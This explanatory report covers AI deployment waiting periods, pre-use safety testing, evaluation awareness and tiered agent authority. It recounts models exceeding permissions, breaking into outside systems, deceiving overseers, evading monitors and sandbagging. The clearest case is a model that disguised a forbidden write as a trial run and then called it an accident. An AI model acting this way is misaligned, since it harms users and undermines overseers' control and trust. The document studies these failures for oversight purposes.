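*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces short-term risk for the first models that could help cause a catastrophe, though its author thinks models at the level of Mythos pose little risk of one. The author is unsure whether a delay reduces risk over one to five years, because public use also teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access. The author allows that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind permanently, so that defenders always have better tools. But that would be expensive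 and take discipline, and if public models later jumped forward, society might be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

Biology may need different treatment from software. The author thinks attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders there, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving many defenders of help. Refusals work less well in computer security because defenders and attackers may make the same requests.

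The objection the author takes most seriously is that public release could help rivals. Anyone can use a public model for their own AI research or train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Both would bring dangerous AI sooner and shrink the leading company's lead. The author still guesses that the benefits of release are greater, and mentions that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research.

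A delay may also help indirectly, because regulators who learn to hold back a release may later be willing to hold back internal use. The author accepts this as a possible reason to support delays, but asks those who rely on it to say so.

Whether someone favours delaying public release depends largely on which disaster they expect first. Someone who expects a terrorist to misuse a chatbot before a misaligned research system causes harm will favour delay, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't refute that view. But delaying public release doesn't make the internal model safer unless the company uses the time to examine it, so several writers have proposed controlling internal use directly.

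### A waiting period before internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a minimum period of safety testing before a developer uses a new model internally. The developer would save checkpoints throughout training and, for each one it wants to use, send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear, such as those in models that work for a long time, keep memories or act in large groups.

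If a company filed a checkpoint every Monday under a ten-day rule, its staff could start using each one on the Thursday of the following week. The best model they could use would always be between 10 and 17 days old, but they would never have to stop work.

Some outside testers have had less than ten days with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

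Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related rule at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that include a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use it to enhance future frontier models. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Patel and Brinton would require a public release instead:

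| Proposal | What the company may not do yet | When it may begin |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Use the model internally, except for safety testing | 10 days after filing the fingerprint, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Amodei | Use the model to enhance future frontier models | After 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's trial | The same | After 14 days |
| Patel | Use the model to build its successor | After 90 days of public use |
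| Brinton | Use the model for internal research | Once the model is public |

Wang's proposal closes some loopholes. A company can't test one model and use another, because changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. It also can't avoid the rule by improving a model in small steps. The rule compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the steps add up until the model is covered. A company that wrongly says a model is not covered would face a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify.

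"Safety testing" is harder to police. Engineers could ask a waiting model to build a better test environment and then train the next model in it, so a safety task would also advance their research. The rule also lets a company keep training the checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Wang considered a stricter version that blocks further training, but thought it would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, which could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed.

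A test period can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, the one activity Wang's rule permits from the first day. The wait would keep such a model away from ordinary work, but outsiders' safety would still depend on the quality of the company's sandbox. Wang's preferred version also requires ten days of testing but no minimum score, so a careless company could wait them out and learn very little. Anthropic's findings from its own testing window before internal use are evidence about how well tests reveal models' faults, not about how long the window should be.

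Waits of the proposed lengths seem to slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

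Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The 126-day delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each successive model has to wait. It is still short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement is not independent support for either.

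Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, and a 60-day wait falls well short of that. This is a serious objection if the purpose is to slow AI down, but the short delay is more of an advantage for Wang's purpose, because a company could examine every new model before relying on it and lose only a few months. The AI Futures Project itself has suggested a much longer lag, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Deciding when a longer wait is worthwhile requires a separate calculation.

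Wang makes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can approve one named checkpoint for that incident alone. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the decision. The exception is narrow, but a company under attack would probably find it easy to obtain.

### Releasing the model first

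Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that time. A model could help build its successor only after 90 days of public use. Brinton would restrict internal research to models that are already public. Under either rule, a company would have to release its best model before using it for this research, so the gap in research use would largely disappear.

Patel responds to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such models are even less fit to build their successors, which he considers the most dangerous job an AI could have. If a company can't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, he argues, it can't trust them to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data.

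This argument is persuasive about monitoring, but a model may be unfit for public release for other reasons. Millions of strangers can try to trick a public model, whereas a company can choose which employees use an internal one and record what they do. A model might follow its developers' intentions and still be tricked by a stranger who keeps trying new prompts. Keeping such a model internal would be reasonable, and its failure with strangers would not show that it was likely to sabotage research.

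Patel's proposal allows for such cases by letting companies build safeguards first and release a restricted version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research only if Fable was also available to the public. Fable might even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for theirs. But the more a company restricts the public version, the less people can learn from it about the internal one. If Fable refuses research tasks, 90 days of public use will provide almost no evidence of how Mythos behaves on those tasks, which are the ones the rule is meant to make safe.

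A company could also release a model in name only, by charging a price that hardly anyone would pay or allowing each customer a handful of questions a day. A regulator would have to define how many people must be able to use the model, and how much of its ability they must be able to use. Brinton's rule has the same gap, and without a minimum period between launch and internal research, a company could begin that research on launch day, before users had found anything.

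The rule would also give managers a new reason to call safeguards finished, even though Patel wants companies to take the time they need. At present, a company that spends an extra month on safeguards loses a month of sales. Under Patel's rule, it would also lose a month of research with its best model. A government that forced a model off the market, as the Commerce Department did in June, could also stop its use in research, unless the law made an exception. People who want stronger limits on AI may welcome this, but a company whose research a single official could halt probably would not.

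### Checking what a company uses inside

Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale but not which model a company's researchers are using, so all these rules need someone to check inside the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips. When a model is used internally, the log would record which model ran, when it ran, whose account it ran on and which research jobs it started. Each company would publish regular summaries, and an outside auditor would verify them.

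Their main aim is to cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in one illustration. They suggest that auditors could use the same logs to verify waiting periods, by comparing the date of each job with the date the model became eligible. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

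Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies might cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could run research on another firm's computers or label it as something else. They say their basic method would not withstand that much pressure, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6% of computing use. That error may be tolerable for a cap, but it is more worrying for a waiting period, because a company that secretly ran its newest model on 6% of its chips could still get a lot of research out of it.

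## Does behaviour under observation predict behaviour in action?

A waiting period gives a company time to test a new model, but that time is wasted if the model behaves differently once people rely on it. Hospitals face the same problem when a silent trial ends, as does a shop after a month of watching its refund agent's previews.

Good behaviour under observation may not last, for four reasons. The test cases may differ from the real ones. Serious failures may be so rare that a test of reasonable length contains none. The system's actions change patients, customers and staff, so records from the observation phase may not describe what happens once it acts. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. These problems need different remedies. Running more tests, for example, makes rare failures easier to catch but doesn't help much with a model that recognises every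 test.

### When the test cases differ from the real ones

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cardiology. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It costs about a twentieth as much as an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and is ten times as common. Doctors can't identify structural heart disease from an ECG alone, but there is growing evidence that AI models can. Researchers need the scan to check a model's answers, so they test the model on patients who have had both. Doctors usually ordered those scans because they suspected a problem. A hospital looking for missed cases would use the model on patients who haven't had the scan.

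Suppose the model catches 80% of people with the disease and correctly clears 80% of those without it. If 40% of the patients in the test are ill, about 73% of the model's warnings are correct. If only 5% of all patients who have an ECG are ill, the share falls to about 17%, although the model is the same. A longer test would not reveal this, because it would add more patients with the same high rate of illness.

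Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing the two groups of patients before a silent trial and adjusting for the differences. They think this could have saved the Toronto kidney team time and resources, but the main cause of the team's problem was a file format, which few people would think to compare.

AI companies find long jobs particularly hard to imitate. Anthropic relies partly on an automated audit, in which one AI model invents situations and plays the user while another responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that the company had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in this audit. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, still reports limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

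Tests can also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic had checked some of its training environments, the tasks on which models learn, with older models that weren't capable enough to find certain ways to cheat, but newer models found them. When Anthropic re-examined the environments in which models learn to operate a computer through its screen, about half either rewarded cheating or left room for it.

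### Why an accurate prediction may not help

A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts differently because of it. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat medical AI as an intervention, much like a drug, to be judged by how patients fare with it compared with how the same patients would have fared without it. A silent trial can't measure that difference, even on exactly the right patients, because it keeps everyone's care the same.

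Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate within six hours, and nine out of ten of its warnings are correct. The warnings don't help if nurses had already noticed those patients or if no treatment works at that stage. A model can even score as accurate while causing harm. If it predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, doctors might stop treating them. Some of those patients could have survived, but their deaths will count as correct predictions. Joshi and colleagues cite research on harmful self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind.

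Before paying for a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, they recommend estimating its effect from existing records by off-policy evaluation. A policy here is a rule for choosing an action in each case. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done, using records of decisions made under an old one. A simple version gives each record a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy would:

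estimate = (1/n) × the sum of [π_new(a given x) / π_old(a given x)] × r

Here n is the number of records, x is what the decision-maker knew, a is the action taken, r is the outcome, and π is the probability that a policy chooses that action.

For example, a model silently flags 1,000 patients, and the hospital is considering a rule that everyone it flags gets early treatment. The doctors could not see the flags and treated half of these patients early, most of them young:

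| Patients | Treated early | Deaths among them | Not treated early | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 younger | 400 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 older | 100 | 20 | 400 | 120 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 170 died. Among the 500 treated early, 40 died, or 8%. Applying that rate to all 1,000 patients gives 80 deaths, which is too low because the treated patients were mostly young and would have done better anyway. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this. Doctors treated 80% of the younger patients early, so each of those counts 1/0.8, or 1.25 times. They treated 20% of the older patients early, so each of those counts five times. Patients not treated early count zero, because the new rule would treat everyone early. Twenty younger and 20 older patients died after early treatment, so the estimate is 20 × 1.25 + 20 × 5, or 125 deaths. The rule would prevent about 45 deaths, half the 90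 implied by the 8% rate.

This works only if doctors sometimes did what the new rule requires, for every kind of patient. If they had never treated an older patient early, the records could not show how early treatment affects older patients. The records must also include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If the doctors picked the older patients who looked strongest without recording why, early treatment would do less for the rest than the estimate implies. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and that analysts need to check how far the result depends on them.

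Off-policy evaluation is much less useful for an agent that takes many steps, because the weights for each step are multiplied together. If clerks would make the agent's choice half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one recorded case in a million would follow the agent's path to the end. A shop could use its records to evaluate a single decision to pay or refuse, provided that clerks had sometimes paid and sometimes refused in similar cases, but it could learn very little about an agent that questions a customer, waits for the reply and then chooses what to do next.

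The people who work with a system also change their behaviour. Anthropic found Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models, so its staff used it more broadly, often gave it wider access, and intervened less. This is partly why Anthropic thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, even though it also considered it the best aligned. A silent phase can't measure this effect, because people relax their supervision only after a system has done real work well.

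### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model once its tests during training looked good enough. Staff could then use early versions in coding agents that act with few approvals. Mythos Preview showed such strong abilities during training that the company worried about damage to its own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and similar internal tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

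During that day, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They ran the automated audit at a larger scale and tested a variant of the model with its internal signs of recognising a test suppressed. They measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could reason without writing its thoughts down. They also looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities). Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Others reviewed its recent behaviour in training.

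In the check most like a silent trial, the team ran the model on a week of real prompts that staff had previously given to coding agents, and used monitoring software to examine what the model did.

The team combined the findings into one recommendation to go ahead, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block. The checks had found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction it had received. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

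The most worrying behaviour appeared only once internal use began. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job that was no longer useful, and it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it put internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the training several times in response. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

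Anthropic admits that it caught none of the most concerning behaviour during the window. Its automated auditor could not convincingly simulate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken many more such sessions. Restricting access to a few people also reduced the variety of work the model was given. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on blatant failures.

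The replay used real work, which should have made the prompts more varied. But staff had written those prompts for earlier models, so the replay couldn't include the jobs that people gave Mythos Preview once they had learned what it could do.

Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks but still thinks it was worthwhile, which seems right. It would have stopped a model that agreed to steal its own weights before that model reached the company's systems, and a one-day delay is minor. The go-ahead was reasonable evidence against such an obvious danger, but not evidence that the model would be careful with other people's jobs.

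### How rare the failures were

After the window, Anthropic used software to review internal traffic after the fact. It counted completions, which are single responses from the model. A long session contains many of them. These are the rates for Mythos Preview, mostly from its early versions:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Less than 0.01% |
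| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential information on pages that outsiders could open | Less than 0.0002% |

Anthropic also found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version.

A rate of 0.01% is one in 10,000, and 0.0002% is one in 500,000. A replay that produces 10,000 completions would have about a 63% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs at the first rate, but only a 2% chance at the second. A team could see no dishonesty in this replay and learn almost nothing about how often it occurs.

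The rates also look smaller because Anthropic counts completions rather than whole jobs. If each completion independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of including an attempt to get around a restriction, a job with 1,000 completions would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. Real attempts probably cluster, because a blocked model may try several times, so the share of jobs affected should be lower than that.

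The monitoring is incomplete, though both calculations assume it covers everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic reviews some kinds of internal traffic fully and only a small sample of others. In one incident it describes, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agent only because the jobs were gone. The published rates cover only what the software examined and recognised, so the true rates across the company could be higher.

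Some failures may be too rare for any test. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 mentions internal discussion of behaviours so uncommon that no feasible number of test conversations could characterise them well, which Anthropic regards as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. The card also describes an outside partner's evaluation in which the model read files outside its closed test environment in one of thousands of trials. Once the partner knew to look for this, it searched its older results and found that the previous model had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

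### What changed for later models

Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the window for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on earlier versions and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, nor the September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on such a window. Anthropic may still have run one for these models, but outsiders can't compare it with the first.

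The changes to monitoring are better documented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its strongest models. For high-risk tests, it has added software that can block an escape attempt before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared during use, so better monitoring of use is probably worth more than a second day of the same tests.

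Anthropic has since committed to trying a 14-day wait, which is much longer than the window but covers only the use of a model to improve future ones. During the wait, staff could still give the model other internal work, including the kind Mythos Preview was doing when it stopped everyone's jobs.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Patients in a silent trial behave the same whether or not a computer is making predictions, and the kidney network could not distinguish a trial from clinical use. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and can often recognise an artificial situation.

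Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal reasoning with a method that can detect a thought even when the model doesn't write it down. It found signs that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Considering that possibility is weaker than believing it, and Anthropic thinks the rate is low enough, alongside its other evidence, to give a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The method was new and Anthropic had not applied it to earlier models, so there are no earlier rates to compare to see whether the problem was growing.

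A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. The news service Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview: Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this had kept the company from learning about important problems.

Researchers can test for the effect by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and running the tests again. If the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, its behaviour should get worse. With Mythos 5, Anthropic saw no dramatic change, and concluded that suspicion was unlikely to be masking egregious behaviour in the kinds of situation it tests. This is better evidence than the 29% figure because it measures how the model's behaviour changes. But it depends on researchers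 identifying the right signs, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness give inconsistent results.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. He argues that it would do much more damage if the model were dangerously misaligned. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a test that makes it suspicious can't distinguish it from a model that always behaves well. If it were suspicious in a random 29% of tests, the other 71% would probably expose it. But if it became suspicious mainly in high-stakes scenarios, where it would otherwise misbehave, even a thousand good results might reveal very little.

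A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone outside the company had mistakenly left the test environment connected. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of how one model, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that its next action would be an attack if the environment was real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". According to the letter, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

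Suspicion of a test made Opus 4.6 more careful, while a false belief that it was in a simulation seems to have made Mythos 5 less careful. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than test behaviour. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell a model what it should not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings that may turn out to be false. If a model is told that there is no internet and then finds a connection, it may decide that the connection is part of the exercise, whereas an instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

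Observation on real inputs has an advantage here, because the requests are genuine and won't look staged. But if the agent issues a refund during a preview and the shop's order history never changes, a capable model may still work out that its actions have no effect.

### OpenAI's simulated security test

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had been working on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that benchmark and added honeypots, which are tempting targets placed as bait. A model could work on the assigned problem or attack the security systems around it. The whole environment was simulated, and the safeguards were in observation-only mode, so they did not intervene.

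GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took the bait in 56% of the tests. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it did not avoid the bait just by giving up.

Here the safeguards only observe, and the model is free to act inside the simulation. If the safeguards had blocked actions, a score of zero could have meant either that Astra left the bait alone or that it was stopped every time. Because they didn't, the difference between 56% and zero is good evidence that Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to attack these targets.

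In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol was given very hard or impossible hacking tasks and told to develop attacks, with the protections that customers' requests normally pass through switched off. The figures therefore don't show that it attacks nearby systems in more than half of its ordinary work, and OpenAI says they do not describe normal production use.

Astra's zero is also limited evidence. OpenAI designed the test after a known failure, while also training its models to respect safety restrictions, so Astra may have improved most on the kind of mistake the test measures. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs or report how often Astra recognised the bait, and a model that can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser may be good at recognising a trap.

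In another test, each run began just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. Trying to get around a refusal is the sort of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, but Astra never did it. OpenAI still planned to release Astra with monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, so it evidently did not think two perfect scores justified leaving the safeguards in observation-only mode.

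### Read-only by instruction and by permission

An observation-only phase is safe only if the system can't change anything. The simplest way to set one up is to tell the agent to read and not write, but the agent may disobey. Anthropic recorded a case in which an early version of Mythos Preview had been told to take only read-only actions. The model needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, so it tried to post one and labelled the command as a trial run that would post nothing. When the command was denied, the model claimed that the attempt had been an accident.

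The instruction had not prevented the attempt. To a language model, an instruction is one consideration among several, and the goal of finishing the task can outweigh it. A permission, like the $500 limit in the shop's payment tool, holds regardless of what the agent has concluded or says about its purpose. The label on the command might have fooled a person skimming a log, but it would not have enabled an account without the right to post to do so.

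A shop that wants its refund agent only to observe should give it an account that can read orders but cannot call the payment tool. GitHub does much the same with its workflow agents. If a later stage requires a person's approval, that person should send it directly to the tool. An agent's report that the manager has agreed is not enough, because Anthropic found rare cases in which its September model overstated what a user had authorised.

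The instruction is still useful because it tells the agent what its job is and makes a refused write useful as evidence. If the shop has told the agent not to pay anyone and the log shows that it tried, the shop has learned something important without losing any money. If the shop had given no such instruction, the attempt might have been an innocent misunderstanding of the job.

Permissions can also fail if someone sets them wrongly or the software enforcing them has a flaw. Anthropic concluded from its July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several. It now wants testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, state the limits in the prompt, and monitor the run as it happens.

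A strict limit can also distort what the observers see. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for its task, or when a fault stopped it from working. If the shop tells a read-only agent to "resolve this refund", the agent can't succeed, and this may cause some of its attempts to write. The shop would do better to ask for a written recommendation, which the agent can produce without using the payment tool.

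## Can the signals for widening or withdrawing authority be fixed in advance?

If a read-only refund agent tries to pay someone, the logged attempt is a warning to the shop. The warning is useful only if someone reads it and is required to act on it. The main reason to settle the response beforehand is that staff who start interpreting the warning only after it appears will have customers waiting and a project to defend.

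### What a usable signal contains

A signal needs six parts before anyone can rely on it. A shop whose agent already pays small refunds alone might write them down like this:

| Part | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Refunds to customers who did not qualify, in a random sample of 200 that a clerk checks each week |
| Threshold | Three or more |
| Reader | The payments manager |
| Deadline | Noon on the day the count arrives |
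| Response | The agent goes back to drafting refunds for staff to send |
| Override | The finance director, in writing, for one week at most |

The measure shouldn't depend on the agent's own account of its work, since Sadon and colleagues found models telling customers that blocked changes had gone through. The threshold should balance false alarms against missed problems. If the agent normally gets one refund in 200 wrong, a weekly sample will contain three or more errors about 8% of the time, so a threshold of three will cause around four false alarms a year. If the error rate jumps to 3%, the same threshold will catch it in the first week about 94% of the time. A threshold of two would catch the jump slightly more often, but would needlessly send the agent back to drafting about once a month.

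The deadline for answering an alarm matters most when the person who should answer it is away. The shop has to decide whether an agent with an unanswered alarm keeps making payments or stops. If it stops, whoever wants it to continue has to justify that. An override is still useful, because the clerk may have misread the policy, but the person whose bonus depends on the agent shouldn't control it.

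Authority should also be harder to regain than to lose. A false alarm gives the clerks a few days of extra work, while restoring a faulty agent costs money. The shop might require 800 more drafts with no more than five errors before letting the agent pay anyone again.

### Readiness gates for disaster mapping

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose a scheme of this kind for agents that analyse satellite images after floods, fires and earthquakes. Rescue services use the resulting maps to send out teams, so a confident wrong map can be worse than a late one. The scheme has five rungs, taken from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. The agent first finds images, then drafts maps for an analyst to edit, then runs longer jobs with checkpoints, then produces maps that a person only has to approve, and finally acts without approval. It climbs one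 rung at a time by passing gates, and goes down if it fails:

| Gate | Setting | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benchmark tasks, some of them unanswerable | Stable results over repeated runs, and enough refusals of the unanswerable tasks |
| R2 | Replay of past emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, within the service's normal tolerance |
| R3 | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Sustained agreement with analysts across types of event |
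| R4 | Outputs go through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| R5 | Minor sub-tasks without approval | Continuous monitoring; any drift revokes the authority |

The first gate measures how likely the agent is to get the same task right k times in a row, which is a stricter test than average accuracy. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 80% when k is one, 40% (4 divided by 10) when k is three, and zero when k is five. A rescue service gets only one map, and this measure gives a better indication than average accuracy of whether that map depends on luck.

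The gate also tests whether the agent declines a task that the data can't support, such as mapping a flood under thick cloud. Angelidis and colleagues found no clear sign, in the three benchmarks that test this, that more accurate models are better at declining. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the solvable tasks (55%) but the lowest rate of rejecting unsolvable ones (17%). Another model, o4-mini, rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks, but by their estimate it also rejected about 23% of the solvable ones. A gate that counted only correct refusals would therefore favour an agent that refuses too much. These models are fairly old and newer ones would probably score higher, but a service would still need to measure both correct and mistaken refusals.

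No agent has formally passed even R1, and Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only the first two rungs. This partly reflects how agents have been tested. Of the 12 benchmark studies they examined, one repeated its runs, three contained unanswerable tasks, and none reported both measures that R1 requires, so an agent might already be good enough without anyone having shown it.

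Each emergency service would set its own numbers, which is sensible because a wrong map of burnt forest matters less than a wrong map of blocked roads. But the last gate, where any drift revokes the agent's authority, can't work as written. In the one benchmark that repeated its runs, the reported spread in a model's score averaged 2.4 percentage points in either direction, even though nothing had changed between runs. A service that took "any drift" literally would withdraw the agent over random variation, and after two or three withdrawals its staff would probably start ignoring the rule. The service would need to specify how large a fall in the score justifies withdrawal, and over how many maps.

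### Error limits that tighten

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, makes software for probation and parole officers, who may each supervise 80 to 100 people or more. One of its tools transcribes meetings and organises the important information from them. If the tool records that someone uses drugs when they said the opposite, the mistake could cost them their liberty. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes the four phases through which the tool has to pass:

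| Phase | Trusted testers | Meetings per week | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | Everything, within two business days |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 | Everything, with an AI grader in parallel |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including everything flagged |
| 4 | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample, while the AI grader checks everything |

Reviewers sort the outputs by the harm they could do. A "bad" output could lead an official to take the wrong action. A "partial" output has a significant mistake, such as a wrong timestamp, that causes trouble but doesn't carry that risk. The tool can move to the next phase only if both error rates are below limits that become stricter at each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back to an earlier phase, even after full release.

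A limit can tighten only if there are enough cases to measure the error rate against it. In the first phase, with 20 meetings a week, a single bad output is 5% of the week's total, so a 1% limit would be of little use. It starts to become useful at 200 a week. But in the third phase, people read only 10% of the outputs, or about 20 a week, no more than in the first. From then on, the measured rate depends mostly on the AI grader, whose standards come from the earlier human reviews and which may miss kinds of errors that those reviews never included. Recidiviz has people keep checking a sample of the outputs that the grader passed, which should eventually reveal such errors.

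A reviewer has to use judgement to decide whether a mistake in the tool's output is bad or only partial. Assigning a task to the wrong person counts as partial, but it could be serious if the task was to attend a drug test. Inagaki writes that moving to the next phase "isn't a judgment call", but this is true only of the final step, when the results are compared with the limit. Inagaki also doesn't give the limits, so the people whose records the tool writes can't tell how many bad outputs Recidiviz would accept.

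### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

A shop or a nonprofit can count its errors, but AI companies have tried to set thresholds for disasters that have never happened. OpenAI had to apply one in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release at its High level, and during development as well at the more severe Critical level.

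OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The prescribed response is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

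The framework includes most of the six parts, though several are loose. For example, it refers to "many" systems without giving a number. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence by comparing automated test results with levels fixed in advance and then applying what the framework calls holistic judgement. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can make the final decision without the group. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board may reverse a decision. The framework has a fast track for sudden risks but no deadline in days.

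### From a possible threshold to a pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before, from tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing.

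Some of the pauses had a different cause. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped its strongest models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, mainly because of an accident that the capability threshold had not predicted.

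These are the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
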